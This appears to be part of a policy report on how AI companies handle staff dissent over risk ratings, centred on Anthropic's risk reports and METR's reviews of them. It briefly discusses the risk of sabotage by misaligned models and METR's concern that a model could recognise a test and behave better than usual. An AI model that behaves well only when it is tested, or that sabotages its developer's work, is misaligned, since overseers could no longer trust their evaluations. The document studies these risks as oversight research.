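AIWI and more than 35 other signatories have campaigned since July 2025 for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Their appeal, *Call on AI companies*, draws on interviews with current and former staff, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected that using them would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

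The appeal gives no numbers for these interviews, and people who talk to a whistleblower support group may be unusually distrustful. Still, employees' discomfort about asking is a practical reason to publish a policy, because they can read a public document without anyone noticing. At least one company has been hostile to the campaign. AIWI told Transformer, for its article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, that an AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

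AIWI has also designed a survey that asks people who work in AI what concerns they might raise, what would stop them and which channels they know about. It includes trivial questions that only someone inside these companies could answer, to screen out impostors. All the questions are optional, so the most frightened employees may skip important ones.

The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% of a company's staff should agree, in an anonymous survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Companies could test this themselves. The NRC would have narrowly missed this standard in 2017, when it scored 69% on a similar question. The institute's review of the nine AI companies includes no such figure for any of them.

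## How AI companies' risk reports handle disagreement

An employee who disputes a risk rating has the best chance of changing it while colleagues are still writing the report. Anthropic has published its process for writing, reviewing and approving risk reports, and some of the resulting disagreements are public.

These steps matter more now than they did at first. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy required safeguards for each capability level and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place. Employees could check the safeguards against a list. Since February 2026, the company has relied more on written arguments that the risk is acceptable, and people can disagree about these arguments even when no one has broken a rule.

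### How Anthropic approves a risk report

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The company's experts assess the risks and write a draft. They ask colleagues for feedback on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and they usually consult trusted outsiders. The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans that depend on it can go ahead.

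After approving the report, the two officials send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the internal feedback. The Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. The board and the Trust must also approve a report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

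This is better in some ways than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's differing professional opinion (DPO) program, because colleagues can object before the rating becomes official and the directors should receive the criticism without anyone having to appeal. But the policy does not require anyone to answer or publish an objection, and it gives the objector no right to appeal. It also doesn't specify the form of the feedback, so the directors might get a two-line summary of a ten-page argument.

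An outside firm is to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed the main steps. The firm could confirm that the experts asked for feedback, but it would not judge whether they should have accepted it.

Employees also need to see the evidence before they can dispute it. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised the full report to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises the full report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest, because some information relevant to the risk assessment has become too sensitive to share across a growing company. The change is reasonable for security, but fewer people can now spot a mistake in the redacted parts.

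### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic has to get a full outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can decide that the redactions go that far, and employees who have read the full report can raise the issue. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. If managers wrongly conclude that it hasn't, Anthropic doesn't have to get the review that might have caught their mistake.

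The Trust can get around this problem because in April 2026 Anthropic gave it the power to request an external review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers. The Trust had not requested one for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. An employee who persuaded the trustees to request a review would get something close to an NRC panel, but the policy gives staff no right to one.

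Outside reviewers in this process must say publicly whether they disagree with any key claim, and why. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct. The company has therefore promised more publicity for outsiders' objections than for its own staff's.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives a similar advisory role to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior safety staff. In the April 2025 version, the group reviews evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. OpenAI keeps a record of the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. Under the framework, OpenAI commits to explaining publicly why it decided to release a model, but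 not to reporting how the group's members were divided. OpenAI told Axios in November 2026 that it had adopted new safety requirements, which may have changed some of these steps.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. In its February 2025 version, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan when a model nears a dangerous level of capability. The framework does not specify how those bodies should handle staff objections.

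### Reviewers who accepted the conclusion but not the argument

Anthropic was unusually open about criticism of its first risk report, publishing two critiques alongside it in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of sabotage by the company's models as very low but not fully negligible. Daniel Ziegler, who had signed the right-to-warn letter, and Evan Hubinger wrote one critique for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote the other.

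Both critiques accepted the rating but questioned some of the evidence and reasoning. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the critiques but did not endorse every concern. They thought more time might have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus. Working with the reviewers also led Anthropic to revise its account of how sabotage might happen, and supported training changes meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful.

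The internal team had the same information as the report's writers. It checked their facts and redid many of the analyses, according to the report's lead author in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. But METR (2025) disclosed that Anthropic had shown it a draft of the internal critique, so the two critiques were not fully independent. Seeing the draft probably saved METR some work and pointed it to weak spots, but it makes the agreement between the two reviews less impressive.

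A February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 reached a similar rating. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) disagreed mainly about Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour. METR thought a model might recognise a test and behave better than usual, which would make the good results less reassuring.

METR was harsher about another February document, the section of Anthropic's general Risk Report on automated research. Anthropic said there was a very low risk that Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field. But it found the evidence in the report inadequate, and would probably have rejected the rating on that evidence alone (METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic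 Risk Report* (2026)).

METR also objected that Anthropic had argued only against full automation. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people chose only the overall direction, AI progress could still speed up enormously.

When a rating is right but the argument for it is weak, the company may reuse the argument for its next model. METR could fill the gaps in the argument for Opus 4.6 because months of public use had provided evidence. That kind of evidence won't exist for a model that a company doesn't release.

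Anthropic also seems to have become less open about its internal critics. What Ziegler and Hubinger had written was public in October 2025, but METR listed an internal review of the February Risk Report among the non-public evidence it received.

### Sixteen employees and one question

The February argument about automated research depended mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's tests. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

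Five of the 16 participants initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them by direct message and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

| | Unlikely | Another answer, or none |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 |
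| After the messages, according to Anthropic's report | 16 | 0 |
| After the messages, according to METR | 15 | 1 |

METR found that one of the five people had never directly answered that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but that doesn't show what the person thought about the survey question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the claim in response, and published one review of the report as it stood and another that allowed for the corrections (METR, 2026).

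Checking whether people have understood a question is reasonable, but Anthropic checked only the answers that implied more risk. Suppose 4 of 16 employees think a model will meet the threshold, the other 12 do not, and a quarter of each group gives the wrong answer because they misread the question. Six employees will then answer "likely", three of them by mistake. If the company contacts only those six, the three will correct themselves and the final count will be three instead of four, because nobody will contact the employee who answered "unlikely" by mistake.

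The messages could also pressure people, since insisting on an alarming answer may be harder in a conversation than on a form. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations. It also thought the survey's wording could nudge people towards low answers. Its title mentioned the formal threshold, and the table with the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

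The most serious problem was the answer scale. If all 16 employees had put the chance of having an automated researcher within three months at 40%, all would have answered "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported unanimous agreement. But a 40% chance would hardly justify calling the risk very low. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in a percentage.

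The sample was also small. Even if 16 randomly chosen researchers had all firmly rejected the idea, about one in six of their colleagues could still have believed it, at 95% confidence. METR recommended a larger sample and more detail on how much each participant had used the model.

### A disputed threshold

Staff opinion played a smaller part in the next dispute, which was about what the threshold should measure. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. On 8 July 2026, the company clarified that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

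Suppose AI ability normally rises by 10 points a year on some scale. Research has become harder, so ability would now rise by only 5 points a year without AI tools, but with them it still rises by 10. One employee compares 10 with 5 and concludes that AI has doubled the pace. Another compares 10 with the usual 10 and sees no change. Both calculations are correct. Anthropic uses the second comparison because it wants the threshold to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady pace could continue without speeding up.

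Anthropic's August Risk Report covered models as of 15 July, a week after this change. According to Mowshowitz, the company accepted that AI was speeding up its research but thought it had not yet doubled the pace. Anthropic also introduced CoBench, a test of how often a model can find the cause of problems that its staff have already solved. Its best internal model, Model 2, scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thought a model that could replace its researchers would score about 85%. Staff could still disagree about the 85%, although they can't change a test result by sending a direct message.

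In a second opinion published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" by then (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). This disagreement is more serious than the one in February because it concerns an official finding and not just the evidence for it. However, a full outside review is compulsory only if Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, so METR's opinion could not require one.

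Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, Anthropic or a rival will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He accepts that companies sometimes have good reasons to relax their rules, but thinks they should need much stronger reasons when a model is about to trigger those rules. Employees who share that worry have particular reason to want a written record, since it would show whether they objected before the threshold changed.

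### One rating through 2026

Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned models rose during 2026.

| Document | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6, February | Very low but not negligible |
| Risk update, April | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Risk Report, August | Low |
| System card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | Low rather than very low |

The documents cover different models, so the rise doesn't show that Anthropic changed its mind about any one of them. In April, Anthropic added that it would have to improve its safeguards faster to keep the risk low. In August, it cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

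The August change is the best place to look for dissent, because the rating did not follow directly from the analysis. Anthropic thought its detailed arguments would "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" (quoted by Mowshowitz), but chose "low" because it had become less certain. Everyone involved may have agreed to be cautious, or some employees may have wanted "very low" and others "medium", the rating Mowshowitz leaned towards, and compromised on "low". Readers can't tell from Anthropic's explanation which of these happened.

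One sentence in the August report does reveal disagreement. On how likely automated research is to cause severe harm, Anthropic wrote that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". It added that such harm was at least plausible once AI could do nearly everything human researchers do. Anthropic could have given readers far more information, without identifying anyone, by including the highest and lowest estimates and the main reason for each.

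The misalignment chapter of the Anthropic report contains a review by the company's own model, Claude, but none of the chapter's headings mentions objections from staff. According to Mowshowitz, Claude shared his worry that developers who know which tests they will run may improve the scores more than the model. Publishing such criticism is useful, but Claude is a poor substitute for a human dissenter because Anthropic trained it and the report assesses the risk from Claude models.

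Some decisions may leave even less of a record. Before giving staff access to Model 2, Anthropic tried the model in a few better-controlled settings and carried out a much shorter review, which Mowshowitz says consisted mostly of discussions among the main people involved. A company may only have time for a quick discussion, but someone overruled in it would have little record of their objection to cite later.

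### Outside evaluators with inside access

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a six-member METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can redact some information. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

METR had worked under tighter restrictions until then. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the August report to work from when they wrote their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

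| METR's review | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report | Some internal documents and answers to questions | Veto and redaction |
| Misalignment, August report | The internal report only | Veto and redaction |
| Automated research, August report | The private report and extensive other internal data | Redaction of non-public information |

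Anthropic did not redact either of the first two reviews, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after the company read their draft. But a reviewer may write more cautiously if the company can block the whole review. For the third review, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing information, which helps readers judge how much a redaction matters.

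In November, OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its own embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter a lot if OpenAI releases the model in the meantime.

Unlike employees, these evaluators can publicly say that a company's finding may be wrong, and the company does not set their pay or write their performance reviews. METR also works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can notice when one company accepts evidence that the other would reject. But a company that dislikes an evaluator's conclusions could choose a different evaluator next time, which might discourage candour much as fear of a bad review discourages an employee.

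Anthropic has compared the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners have government backing and a bank can't replace them. Little Harbor, the consultants at the Millstone nuclear plant, had similar backing from the NRC, which kept the reactors shut. Nobody can keep an AI model off the market on the grounds that its developer has failed to answer METR.

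Employees can also object before the company makes a decision, while METR's November review appeared almost four months after the date that the August report covered. They may also know about problems that no outsider would think to look for. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons requests did not run on its platforms for collecting human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic published its February ratings while the filters were off. Someone who worked on those platforms could have spotted the gap and challenged the rating for biological weapons, but a reviewer who read only the report would have had little reason to ask about the filters.

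Employee-like access makes such discoveries more likely, though six people can't follow the work of thousands. They could learn more by interviewing staff from every team, as Little Harbor did at Millstone, and asking each person in confidence how they would rate the risk. METR could then publish the range of answers and the main reasons without naming anyone.
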